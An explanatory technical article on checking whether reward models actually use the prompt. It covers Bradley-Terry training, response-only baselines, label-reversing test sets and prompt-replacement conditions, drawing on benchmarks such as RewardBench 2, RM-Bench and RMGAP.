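# Testing whether reward models read the prompt by removing or replacing it

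## Why a reward model can score well without using the prompt

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human ratings because they could never collect ratings for every output of a model in training. The same response can deserve a high score under one prompt and a low score under another. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for automated judges of text, gives an example. When the prompt asks for the capital of Spain, the false response "Barcelona" should be preferred to the true response "1+1=2", because it at least tries to answer the question.

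A reward model that ignored the prompt would have no basis for that ranking, but it could still do well on many standard tests. One way to test whether a model uses the prompt is to remove or replace it and check whether the model still scores the same response higher. This check is useful because of how developers train reward models.

### Training on preference pairs

Developers use reward models in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also describes using them to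 prepare data. Developers sample many responses, rank them by score and keep the best for further training. In all three uses, any errors in the ranking carry over into the result.

The basic design of reward models has hardly changed since Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives this as the standard architecture. Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and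 a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Language models now do some of this labelling. For example, one dataset that Malik and colleagues trained on contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

To turn the labels into a training signal, developers mostly rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The reward gap is the score of one response minus the score of the other under the same prompt, and its sign is the model's verdict. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap into a probability that the chosen response is the better one:

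$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for the pair, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta r) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta r}\right)$$

*RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark for reward models, includes two answers that define "armed robbery", one in terse and formal language, the other casually and at length. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop, and the label favours the casual answer. Before training, the reward model gives both answers a score of 1.1, so the gap $\Delta r$ is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. After training, the casual answer scores 2.9 and the formal one −0.3, so the gap is 3.2, the probability is 0.961 and the loss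 is 0.040. (The scores are invented, but follow a conference slide by Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*.) The pair has lost most of its influence on further training, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size $1-\sigma(\Delta r)$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.04.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If a model added some amount $b(x)$ to every score it gave under prompt $x$, the amount would cancel in the subtraction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states as a formal proposition that such prompt shifts leave all the preference probabilities unchanged. Raw scores may therefore change with the prompt while the ranking of responses stays the same, so a test that finds only a change in scores is not evidence that the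 prompt affects the ranking.

### How the loss can fall without the prompt

The calculation above does not specify how the model arrived at its gap of 3.2, and Mao and colleagues base their argument on this. There are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so different training examples typically contain different response pairs. The loss falls as the gap within each pair widens, and a model can widen every gap by telling the two responses apart without using the prompt.

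Suppose each response in the training set appears under only one prompt. For any reward model $r$, however heavily it relies on prompts, let $s(y)$ be the score that $r$ gives response $y$ under the prompt $y$ came with. The function $s$ depends only on the response, but it produces the same score gap as $r$ on every training pair. The two therefore have the same loss, so the loss cannot favour $r$ over $s$, however much such data is used.

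In the robbery example, suppose the model scores the casual answer 2.9 and the formal answer −0.3 because the casual one is longer. It ranks the training pair correctly, since the longer answer is the right one there. If the answers stay the same but the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, the request *RMGAP* actually pairs with the formal answer, the scores don't change and the model prefers the wrong answer.

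| Situation | Casual answer | Formal answer | Better answer | Gap (better minus worse) | Probability given to the better answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop prompt, before training | 1.1 | 1.1 | casual | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Workshop prompt, after training | 2.9 | −0.3 | casual | 3.2 | 0.961 | 0.040 |
| Legal-definition prompt, after training | 2.9 | −0.3 | formal | −3.2 | 0.039 | 3.240 |

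If the last row were in the training data, its loss of 3.24 would strongly push the model to correct the error. Ordinary preference data seldom contain such a row, because annotators compare several responses to one prompt and rarely see the same two responses under another prompt.

Memorising scores for particular responses can lower the training loss, but it wouldn't help on a benchmark, which uses new pairs. To do well on new pairs without the prompt, a model needs features that correlate with the label across the whole dataset, and preference data have them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives the usual example. People tend to prefer detailed and comprehensive responses, which take more words, so length comes to predict the label. A feature that predicts the label without being what makes the response good is called a shortcut. Liu,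 Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the chosen responses are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The InstructGPT reward models matched the preferences of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, so even a less reliable shortcut could produce a respectable score.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training pairs. Both responses in a pair are always on topic, so the model isn't trained to give a low score to a response that answers a different prompt. They also show that if a feature such as length correlates perfectly with how well a response serves its prompt, a model that scores responses by that feature fits the labels as well as one that scores them by how well they serve the prompt.

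The loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt, but training may not produce one that does. A reward model starts out as a language model, which has already learned to relate answers to questions. Some results also suggest that reward models are not generally blind to prompts. *RewardBench 2* has a section in which one response answers the prompt and three others answer slightly different questions. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one of the wrong responses covers the long-term environmental effects. Random guessing would score 25% on this section, and the model ranked first in the benchmark's table scores 98.4%. This is decent evidence that the model uses the prompt, but not proof, because different procedures produced the right and wrong responses, which may therefore differ in ways unrelated to the question.

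Mao and colleagues report contrary evidence. They swapped prompts in one published reward model and found that the gaps stayed centred on their original values. They also tried training data that a response-only scorer cannot fit. For a random half of the pairs in SHP, a public preference dataset, they added a copy with the labels reversed and a sentence appended to the prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the originally chosen one was longer, and for the longest possible response otherwise. On a pair and its copy, a scorer that ignores the prompt can do no better than a gap of zero, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each. A small reward model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, against 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues conclude that the response still dominated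 the gap, but that the model now leaned towards the originally rejected responses. Both scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give on two-way choices, and the appended sentences are crude, so the experiment is weak evidence about large reward models. It does suggest that adding contradictory pairs does not always make a reward model use the prompt.

### The experiments of 2018

The idea of hiding part of the input comes from research on natural language inference, where a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses of SNLI, a large dataset for which crowd workers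 wrote hypotheses to fit given labels. It classified 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The classifier could use clues in how the workers wrote, since they tended to use words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions and to add a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", to neutral hypotheses.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On one dataset it scored 86.6% without the premise, higher than the 80.6% that the best published system had scored with it.

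Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong systems that received both sentences. They split the SNLI test set into items their premise-blind classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best system scored 93.4% on the former and 72.7% on the latter. They attributed the drop to heavy reliance on the clues, which seems right. But without the premise, a system could not score close to 72.7% on items where the clues fail. Researchers have since disagreed about what a partial-input result implies about a full-input model.

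The experiment can be applied to preference data by treating the prompt as the premise and the two responses as the hypothesis. The clues can come from language models as well as from human habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on inference data written by language models, and that clues learned from one model's text transfer better to another model's text than to human text. Most responses in current preference pairs also come from language models.

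### Three questions to keep apart

A response-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested on responses without their prompts. It measures how well the responses alone predict the preference labels, which is a property of the data and can be tested without a reward model. High accuracy means that the data contain regularities a reward model could exploit. Some of these are shortcuts, but others are good reasons to prefer one response over another. For example, one rejected geometry answer in *RewardBench 2* claims that 80° is greater than 90°, which is a fault under any prompt. Preference data differ in this respect from natural language inference data, where a hypothesis has no correct label without a premise.

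Whether a reward model's verdict changes with the prompt is a question about that particular model, since two models trained on the same pairs may differ. The usual measure is verdict agreement, the share of pairs on which the model picks the same response with the original prompt and with the prompt removed or replaced. Benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence. If a reward model gets many more labels right than classifiers that see only the responses, it probably uses the prompt for some of them, unless a stronger classifier would have matched it. If the classifiers do nearly as well, the reward model may or may not be using the prompt.

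Testing whether a reward model's verdict changes in the right direction measures its competence, and requires a label for the new prompt. Removing the prompt alone can't test this, because there is often no correct verdict without a prompt. *RMGAP* can test it because it writes a separate prompt to suit each of several responses to the same request. As the prompt changes, a competent reward model should give its top score to the response that the prompt was written to suit.

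A reward model can be sensitive to the prompt and still fail on competence. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Responses that a language model had written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.153. An increase common to both sets of responses cancels when the model compares responses under one prompt, like the term $b(x)$ above. The difference between the two increases, 0.178, does not cancel, so changing the demographic detail shifts the reward gap between the two sets. A measure of sensitivity would count that shift as use of the prompt.

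## Choosing response pairs for the test

If one response in a pair is clear and correct and the other is garbled, a perfect judge picks the clear one with or without the prompt, so its verdicts under the two conditions agree on 100% of such pairs. A model that ignores prompts also reaches 100%. The two judges differ only on pairs where the better response depends on the prompt, so the share of such pairs in the test set largely determines the result.

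In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the same models on datasets that differ in how many response pairs are ambiguous without context. Each prompt comes with a context, an added sentence or short scenario describing what the user wants. On Preference Bench, where few pairs are ambiguous without the context, UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored 91.0% with it and 88.8% without it. On the researchers' own dataset, RPR (for "reasonable preference reversal"), where every pair is ambiguous without the context, UltraRM scored 87.6% with it and 52.3% without it.

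These are accuracies, but they limit how often a judge's verdicts can agree with and without the context. If a judge is right on a share $a$ of pairs with some information and on a share $b$ without it, its two sets of verdicts agree on at least $a+b-1$ and at most $1-|a-b|$ of the pairs. For UltraRM, that means at least 79.8% on Preference Bench and at most 64.7% on RPR. A tester with only one of these datasets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which dataset it was. Pitis and colleagues hid only the context, not the prompt, but hiding the prompt raises the same problem.

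### Sorting pairs by whether the prompt is needed

A tester can sort pairs with two rounds of judging, using people or strong LLM judges (general language models instructed to compare responses). In one round, the judges see only the two responses and either choose the better one or answer that it depends on the prompt. In the other, different judges also see the prompt. The tester then compares the results of the two rounds to put each pair into one of four groups.

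| Judges without the prompt | Judges with the prompt | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree, same response | Prompt not needed | Two accounts of Schrödinger's cat, identical except that one wrongly says it illustrates quantum entanglement |
| Split | Agree | Prompt needed | Two openings for an essay in favour of pineapple on pizza, one about nutrition and history, the other about restaurant profits |
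| Agree | Agree, other response | Responses alone mislead | A plain answer to the question asked and a polished answer to a neighbouring question |
| Any | Split | No reliable label, discard | Two equally good answers, with a label that reflects one annotator's taste for length |

Without the second round, a tester would mistake the last group for pairs that need the prompt, because judges disagree about equally good responses whether or not they see the prompt. Pairs of equally good responses are common. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates between human annotators of 66% and 63% on two widely used preference datasets, where random choices would give 50%. The paper's benchmark, LLMBar, includes only pairs in which one response objectively follows the instruction better, and two experts agreed on 94% of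 a sample of 80 pairs.

Five judges per round is a reasonable number. If all five guessed, they would still be unanimous on one pair in sixteen, so a few pairs will end up in the wrong group by chance. LLM judges should see each pair in both orders, since some favour the response in a particular position. When Zeng and colleagues had Falcon-180B-Chat reason before answering, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 12% of the time. The judges should also come from several model families. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank the outputs of the language model they were built from higher than other reward models do, and they note that earlier work had documented such a preference in LLM judges. People should check at least a sample from each group.

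Judges will sometimes guess the prompt from the responses. For example, a refusal that begins by declining to explain how to build a tattoo gun reveals the question. A pair containing such a response still counts as one that doesn't need the prompt, because a reward model can make the same inference when the prompt is missing.

The agreement to expect from a good model also depends on the sizes of these groups. For illustration, suppose 70% of the pairs do not need the prompt, 20% need it, and on 10% the responses alone mislead. A competent judge that guesses when it has to would make the same choice with and without the original prompt on all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third, for a total of 80%. If the shares were 95%, 4% and 1%, the total would be 97%, three points below the 100% of a judge that ignores prompts. Reporting agreement separately for each group keeps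 the pairs that do not need the prompt from hiding the difference between the two judges.

### Training a response-only baseline

Judges sort individual pairs, whereas a response-only baseline, a classifier trained without the prompts, gives a figure for a whole dataset and can pick up statistical clues that people overlook. The natural choice of classifier is the pretrained language model that the reward model was built from, trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Pairs that share a prompt must all go into the training set or all into the test set, or the classifier may recognise responses it has already seen. It helps to also train a copy with the prompts included, to check that the training works, and a classifier given only the difference in length between the two responses.

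Apart from sampling error, the baseline's accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy of the best possible rule that uses only the responses. A reward model could therefore match the baseline while ignoring every prompt, and it might score higher by using clues that the baseline missed. This makes baseline accuracy near 50% weak evidence that the responses contain no clues, especially if the classifier is small or has little training data.

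The value of $b^*$ also limits verdict agreement. With an empty prompt, a reward model sees only the responses, so its accuracy cannot exceed $b^*$. If its accuracy with prompts is $a$, removing the prompt must change its verdict on at least $a-b^*$ of the pairs, so agreement can be at most $1-(a-b^*)$. For example, if $a$ is 85% and $b^*$ is 65%, agreement can be at most 80%. In practice the tester knows only $b$. If the measured agreement is higher than $1-(a-b)$, the reward model without its prompts is a better response-only classifier than the baseline, and the tester should train a stronger baseline.

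### Measuring clues in bits

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turned comparisons of this kind into a set of tests for datasets. Their measure is usable information, the amount by which an input $X$ helps a given family of models $\mathcal{V}$ to predict a label $Y$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p$ that any model in the family can achieve with the input, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity with a blank input. In most of the experiments, the family was T5-base, a small language model from 2020. Zhang and colleagues trained it once with the inputs and once with blanks, then took the difference between the two averages on held-out data. A two-way label carries at most one bit. A classifier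 that is always 65% confident and right 65% of the time extracts 0.066 bits when the labels are evenly split.

To examine a feature $\Phi$, such as the difference in length between the responses, they used two further quantities. $I_{\mathcal{V}}(\Phi \to Y)$ is the information about $Y$ that the feature gives on its own. The feature is "applicable" if this exceeds 0.01 bits. $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid \Phi)$ is the information that the full input adds once the model has the feature. The feature is "sufficient" if this is below 0.01 bits.

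SHP consists of pairs of Reddit comments, with preference measured by upvotes. T5-base extracted 0.117 bits from the full input and 0.066 bits from the length difference alone, and the full input added 0.069 bits to the length difference. HH-helpful consists of chatbot replies that crowd workers compared for helpfulness. Length alone gave 0.037 bits on this dataset, and the full input added 0.079. Length therefore provides some, but not all, of the usable information about preference in both datasets. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the shorter SHP response until it was as long as the other, the padded pairs still yielded 0.031 bits. The SHP figures also imply that T5-base got 0.135 bits from the text and the length difference together, more than from the text alone. Either T5-base was poor at inferring length from the text or the estimates are noisy.

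The test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, concerned language instead of length. T5-base extracted 0.0247 bits from the full input and only 0.0003 from the non-English parts. The low figure for the full input suggests that T5-base hardly learned these labels. A current model would probably extract more, so the figures are best read as what a small model could find in 2024.

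The same tests could separate the responses from the prompt, though none of these features does. If $\Phi$ is the pair of responses without the prompt, the applicability test measures the response-only baseline in bits, and the sufficiency test shows whether the prompt adds anything the model can use.

### Building a label-reversing set

A tester can use sorting and baselines to describe existing pairs. In a label-reversing set, the same two responses appear under two prompts, and the better response changes with the prompt, so a reward model cannot succeed using the responses alone.

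1. Find two prompts on the same subject that need different answers.
2. Generate an answer to each with the same model and settings, so that the answers are of similar quality.
3. Cross them, by putting both answers under both prompts. This gives two comparisons, and each answer should win one.
4. Have judges label each comparison without knowing which prompt an answer was written for. Keep the item only if they choose the expected answer both times.
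5. Balance length and format between the two answers.

For the first step, Zeng and colleagues give a rule that a program can apply to any large collection of instructions $\mathcal{D}$. For an instruction $I$, it finds the most similar other instruction whose similarity stays below a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

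Similarity here is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. If the threshold is too high, one answer may fit both prompts. If it is too low, the wrong answer will be so far off topic that the item tests very little.

RPR holds the prompt fixed and varies the context. In the pineapple example above, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay. One context calls for nutritional facts and history, the other for the economic impact on the food industry, and each favours a different one of the two openings. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data. People checked 100 samples for each type of context and agreed with the labels 97% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion and 95% when it was a longer scenario. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember a user's preferences, holds the request and the remembered preference fixed and varies the situation,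 so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. Both situations use the same four replies. One reply answers an unrelated task, which helps to distinguish a model that misjudges the situation from one that fails to take the request into account.

Checking the label matters most when the reversal is indirect. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for reward models that infer a user's taste from examples of earlier choices. The test reverses the preferences in those examples without changing any text. This does not guarantee that the user would now prefer the other response, so the test keeps a reversed version only if the dataset contains users who match the reversed preferences and all of them prefer the other response.

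Balancing matters even though each answer wins once and loses once, so that length cannot predict the label, because a large difference in length or format can hide a real effect of the prompt. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly such differences can affect a reward model's choices. On factual questions, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 preferred the correct answer 83.61% of the time when both answers were concise, but 3.83% of the time when the correct answer was concise and the wrong one detailed. With a similar length difference on a label-reversing item, the model might take the prompt into account and still pick the longer answer both times.

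Liu and colleagues balanced format by having GPT-4o summarise an answer or strip its formatting. A tester can also drop pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. When Zhang and colleagues removed the SHP pairs in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, 110,000 of 199,000 pairs remained, and training a language model on them lowered its preference accuracy by only 0.11 points.

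A simpler way to reverse labels is to append an instruction to an ordinary prompt. Pitis and colleagues added a statement that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. UltraRM should then have disagreed with most of the original labels, which were human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. It still agreed with 71.9% of them, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. But requests for bad answers are probably rare in preference data, and a model may handle them poorly while making good use of ordinary prompts, so crossed prompts that real users might write are better evidence.

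### Why a prompt-blind judge gets exactly half

Take an item with prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, where $y_1$ is better under $x_1$ and $y_2$ is better under $x_2$. A judge whose ranking ignores the prompt has scores of the form $r(x,y) = s(y) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is again a shift common to all responses. The reward gap is then the same under both prompts:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2) = s(y_1) - s(y_2) = r(x_2,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)$$

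The judge picks the same response under both prompts: $y_1$ if this gap is positive and $y_2$ if it is negative. Since $y_1$ is right under $x_1$ and $y_2$ is right under $x_2$, the judge gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. Over $n$ items it gets exactly $n$ of $2n$ comparisons right, and it never gets both comparisons in an item right. This holds for any $s$, however well it judges response quality.

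The argument assumes that the gap is never zero. Counting a tie as half a point keeps the total at one half, but counting it as an error lowers the total. The argument also assumes that the judge's verdict is fixed. A judge that picks $y_1$ at random with probability $p$, independently each time, still averages one half, but it gets both comparisons right with probability $p(1-p)$, which can be as high as 25%. Reward models are deterministic apart from small numerical effects, so this matters mainly for LLM judges that sample their answers. Presentation order also matters for LLM judges. A judge that always picks the first response would get both comparisons right if the tester listed the better response first each time. The order should stay the same within an item, or the judge should see both orders.

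Pitis and colleagues report accuracies between 49.4% and 52.3% on RPR without the context. If they had tested both members of every pair, a reward model without ties would have scored exactly 50%, so these figures probably come from one member of each pair.

Accuracy on complete items also limits how often a model gets both comparisons right. If it does so on a share $w$ of items and gets both wrong on a share $l$, its accuracy is

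$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w-l}{2}$$

so $w$ is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 70% means that the prompt moved the verdict in the right direction on at least 40% of items.

Crossing removes every shortcut that depends on the responses alone, but it leaves shortcuts that depend on the prompt and response together. The simplest is word overlap. In the pineapple item, one context mentions nutritional facts and its matching answer contains "nutritional", while the other mentions economic impact and its answer contains "economic". A program that counted shared words could get both right. The same shortcut appears in natural language inference, where Zhang and colleagues found that the words shared by premise and hypothesis held almost 30% of the usable information in SNLI. A tester can guard against word overlap by running a word-overlap scorer on the finished set and rewriting the prompts where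 it succeeds.

### What existing benchmarks offer

Several public benchmarks look suitable for a prompt-removal test, but in most of them each pair of responses appears under only one prompt.

| Set | Source of the worse response | Does the better response change with the prompt? | Score of a prompt-blind judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar "Neighbor" | A stronger source answering a similar instruction | No | Not fixed by the design |
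| RewardBench 2 "Focus" | Models answering rewritten prompts | No | Not fixed by the design |
| RM-Bench | Injected errors, failed attempts, altered system prompts | No | Not fixed by the design |
| RPR | A response suited to the opposite context | Yes | 50% |
| RMGAP | Responses suited to the other three prompts | Yes | 50% of pairs, 25% when choosing among four |

The 134 Neighbor items in LLMBar come closest to pairs in which the responses alone would mislead a judge. In most of them, the correct response is a 7-billion-parameter model's answer to the instruction, and the wrong one is an answer to a similar but different instruction, written by people or a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, then discarded the pairs that most of the eight verdicts got right. A judge that favours polish tends to choose the wrong response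 in the remaining pairs. Two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research toolkit, scored 17.9% and 38.1%, far enough below 50% to suggest that surface quality outweighed the instruction. The filtering also makes the set harder for some judges than for others, and Zeng and colleagues warn that their adversarial items are especially hard for judges based on ChatGPT.

Using the neighbouring instruction as the second prompt could turn a Neighbor item into a label-reversing one, because the strong response would win under the prompt it was written for. The quality gap between the responses would make that comparison easy and the original one hard, so regenerating both with one model would be better. The labels would also need rechecking, because Zeng and colleagues edited some items by hand.

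The 495 Focus items in RewardBench 2 follow LLMBar's method. A language model rewrote each prompt with slight differences, and the three off-topic responses were generated from the rewritten prompts. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not every item. They also trained reward models, and the same starting model scored 71.3% on Focus after training on one preference dataset and 93.7% after training on another. A response-only baseline would help to show whether the second dataset taught the model to use the prompt or only to recognise some mark of the off-topic responses. Scoring the responses under both the original and the rewritten prompts would show this more directly.

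RM-Bench takes both responses for most items from GPT-4o, to keep a reward model from succeeding by recognising a stronger model's style. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for allowing this by pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's. For factual questions, they got GPT-4o to insert errors into its own correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and kept a correct and an incorrect one. For harmless prompts that sound alarming, the wrong response is a refusal from GPT-4o under an overcautious system prompt. For harmful prompts, the wrong response comes from a different model with its safety training removed.

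Many of these faults are visible without the prompt, including the one in the Schrödinger's cat example, so a good model should show high agreement on such pairs. The safety items are a partial exception, because a refusal is right for 284 prompts and wrong for 157, but a judge that always preferred refusals would still score 64%. Some RM-Bench pairs are also so close that a trivial change to the input could flip the verdict. For example, one reward model gave the correct account of the cat 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

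In each of *RMGAP*'s 1,097 instances, language models answer one request in four styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model that sees all four answers then writes a prompt tailored to each. Each answer serves as the wrong response for the other three prompts, so no bad responses are written separately. Any two answers in an instance form a crossed item with their two prompts, so a judge that ignores the prompt and never gives ties gets exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. It also picks the same one of the four answers every time, so it is right for one prompt in four. The best pairwise score among 24 models is 69.97%, which means that model gets both comparisons right on at least about 40% of crossed items. The best score for choosing among four is 49.27%. A 7-billion-parameter language model that rated each response separately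 scored only 43.77% on pairs, probably because such judges often give several responses the same rating and *RMGAP* counts ties as errors.

*RMGAP* also measures whether a model ranks the four answers identically when the prompt is paraphrased. A judge that ignores the prompt would score 100% on this measure, so the score means little without the accuracy figures. The answers differ in length by design, and the set tests whether a model adjusts to the requested style, so a reward model could do badly on it while reliably rejecting answers to the wrong question. Language models wrote the prompts and checked quality, and people inspected a random 20% of the data, but *RMGAP* doesn't report how often people agreed with the labels. Anyone using it for a prompt-removal test should have people label a sample first, because wrong labels would make a model that uses the prompt well look worse than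 it is.

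## Removing or replacing the prompt

After finding suitable pairs, the tester decides what to give the reward model in place of each prompt. The options range from an empty prompt to a reworded version of the original, and they test different things. An empty prompt withholds information, while a prompt about another subject supplies wrong information, and a model may perform well with one and badly with the other.

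Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, describe a prompt-replacement procedure in enough detail to copy. Poolwise is a method for testing how well reward models select training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. As a diagnostic, the researchers also rescored each response under a series of substitute prompts and measured how far its score fell. A test of verdict agreement can use the same substitutes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew random substitutes for each response, but a verdict test should draw them for each pair, so that both responses are scored under the same text. Otherwise the shift $b(x)$, which varies by prompt, would not cancel in the reward gap.

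One example is a RewardBench item used in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The rejected response is longer and is a full sentence, but it names three animals, so the short answer is better largely because the prompt asks for two. The paraphrase in the table also comes from *reWordBench*, the generic instruction comes from Poolwise, and the other substitutes are illustrative.

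| Condition | Prompt the model receives | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | Short |
| Empty | (nothing) | Undefined |
| Generic | Please respond. | Undefined |
| Random | Write a cover letter for a job at a bank. | Neither fits |
| Matched length | Explain why the sky looks blue to human eyes. | Neither fits |
| Nearest by word overlap | Name two bird species that live in the rainforest. | Neither fits |
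| Nearest by embedding | What are some common sea creatures? | Long |
| Related task | Explain how dolphins and sharks breathe. | Neither fits |
| Changed detail | Name three animal species that live in the ocean. | Long |
| Paraphrase | Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. | Short |

### Empty and generic prompts

The empty-prompt condition tests whether the responses alone are enough to produce the model's preference. If the model switches to the long answer when the ocean question is removed, it probably preferred the short answer because of the question. The switch would also be reasonable, since the long answer is more informative and the request for two animals is gone.

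An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret because a model can sometimes infer the prompt from the responses. Neither ocean answer reveals that the user wanted exactly two species, but a worked solution to a maths problem may restate the whole problem. The verdict could then stay the same even though the model normally uses the prompt.

The generic-prompt condition replaces the prompt with an ordinary sentence, so the input at least has its usual form. The fixed instructions in Poolwise are "Please respond.", "Write something." and the empty prompt, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treat as another generic text. Even a generic instruction has some content. A three-word reply is acceptable after "Please respond.", but "Write something." sounds like a request for a piece of writing, which the long answer fits slightly better.

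There is little evidence on how much the choice of replacement text matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a single set of results for generic prompts, without separate results for each text. Another of their experiments suggests that filler text can matter, though it replaced the response instead of the prompt. They paired every prompt with the same stock reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.") and measured how its scores correlated, across prompts, with the average scores of the real responses. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the correlation was 0.34 with the stock reply and 0.55 with an empty one. For ArmoRM, another reward model of about the same size, it was close to zero with both.

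A tester can measure the effect by running all three fixed texts and comparing their verdicts with one another. If "Please respond." and "Write something." lead to different verdicts on 8% of pairs, an 8% difference between either of them and the original prompt is weak evidence about whether the model uses the prompt.

### Prompts written for something else

In the replaced-prompt conditions, the model receives a real prompt that belongs to another response. The simplest version picks prompts at random. Poolwise draws four for each response, with a fixed seed so that others can repeat the draw. Using several prompts reduces the influence of any odd one. Four seems to be enough, since using three changed one of the paper's accuracy measures by only about 0.01.

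Random prompts can make a model seem to use the prompt less than it does. Neither ocean answer addresses the cover-letter prompt, so a model that uses the prompt might lower both scores by the same amount and rank the answers by a remaining difference, such as length. Its verdict would stay the same even though the mismatch had affected the scores. The six main models in Poolwise did score responses lower under random prompts, by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, but that doesn't show which of two mismatched responses they would score higher. Verdict agreement under random prompts is therefore best read alongside the change in scores.

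A random prompt also tends to differ in length from the original, and a reward model may react to the length. To rule this out, Poolwise has a condition that draws four random prompts whose word counts are within 10% of the original's. The ocean prompt has nine words, so only other nine-word prompts qualify. A tester with a small dataset may need a looser rule for short prompts. If the matched prompts give the same result as the unmatched ones, length does not explain the result.

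The nearest prompts make a harder test because the model can't rely on an obvious change of subject. Poolwise finds the four nearest in two ways. One compares words using TF-IDF, a standard weighting that gives more weight to words found in few other prompts. The other compares embeddings, numerical representations in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. Both searches exclude prompts from the same conversation, because the nearest match could otherwise be an earlier or later turn that the response also suits.

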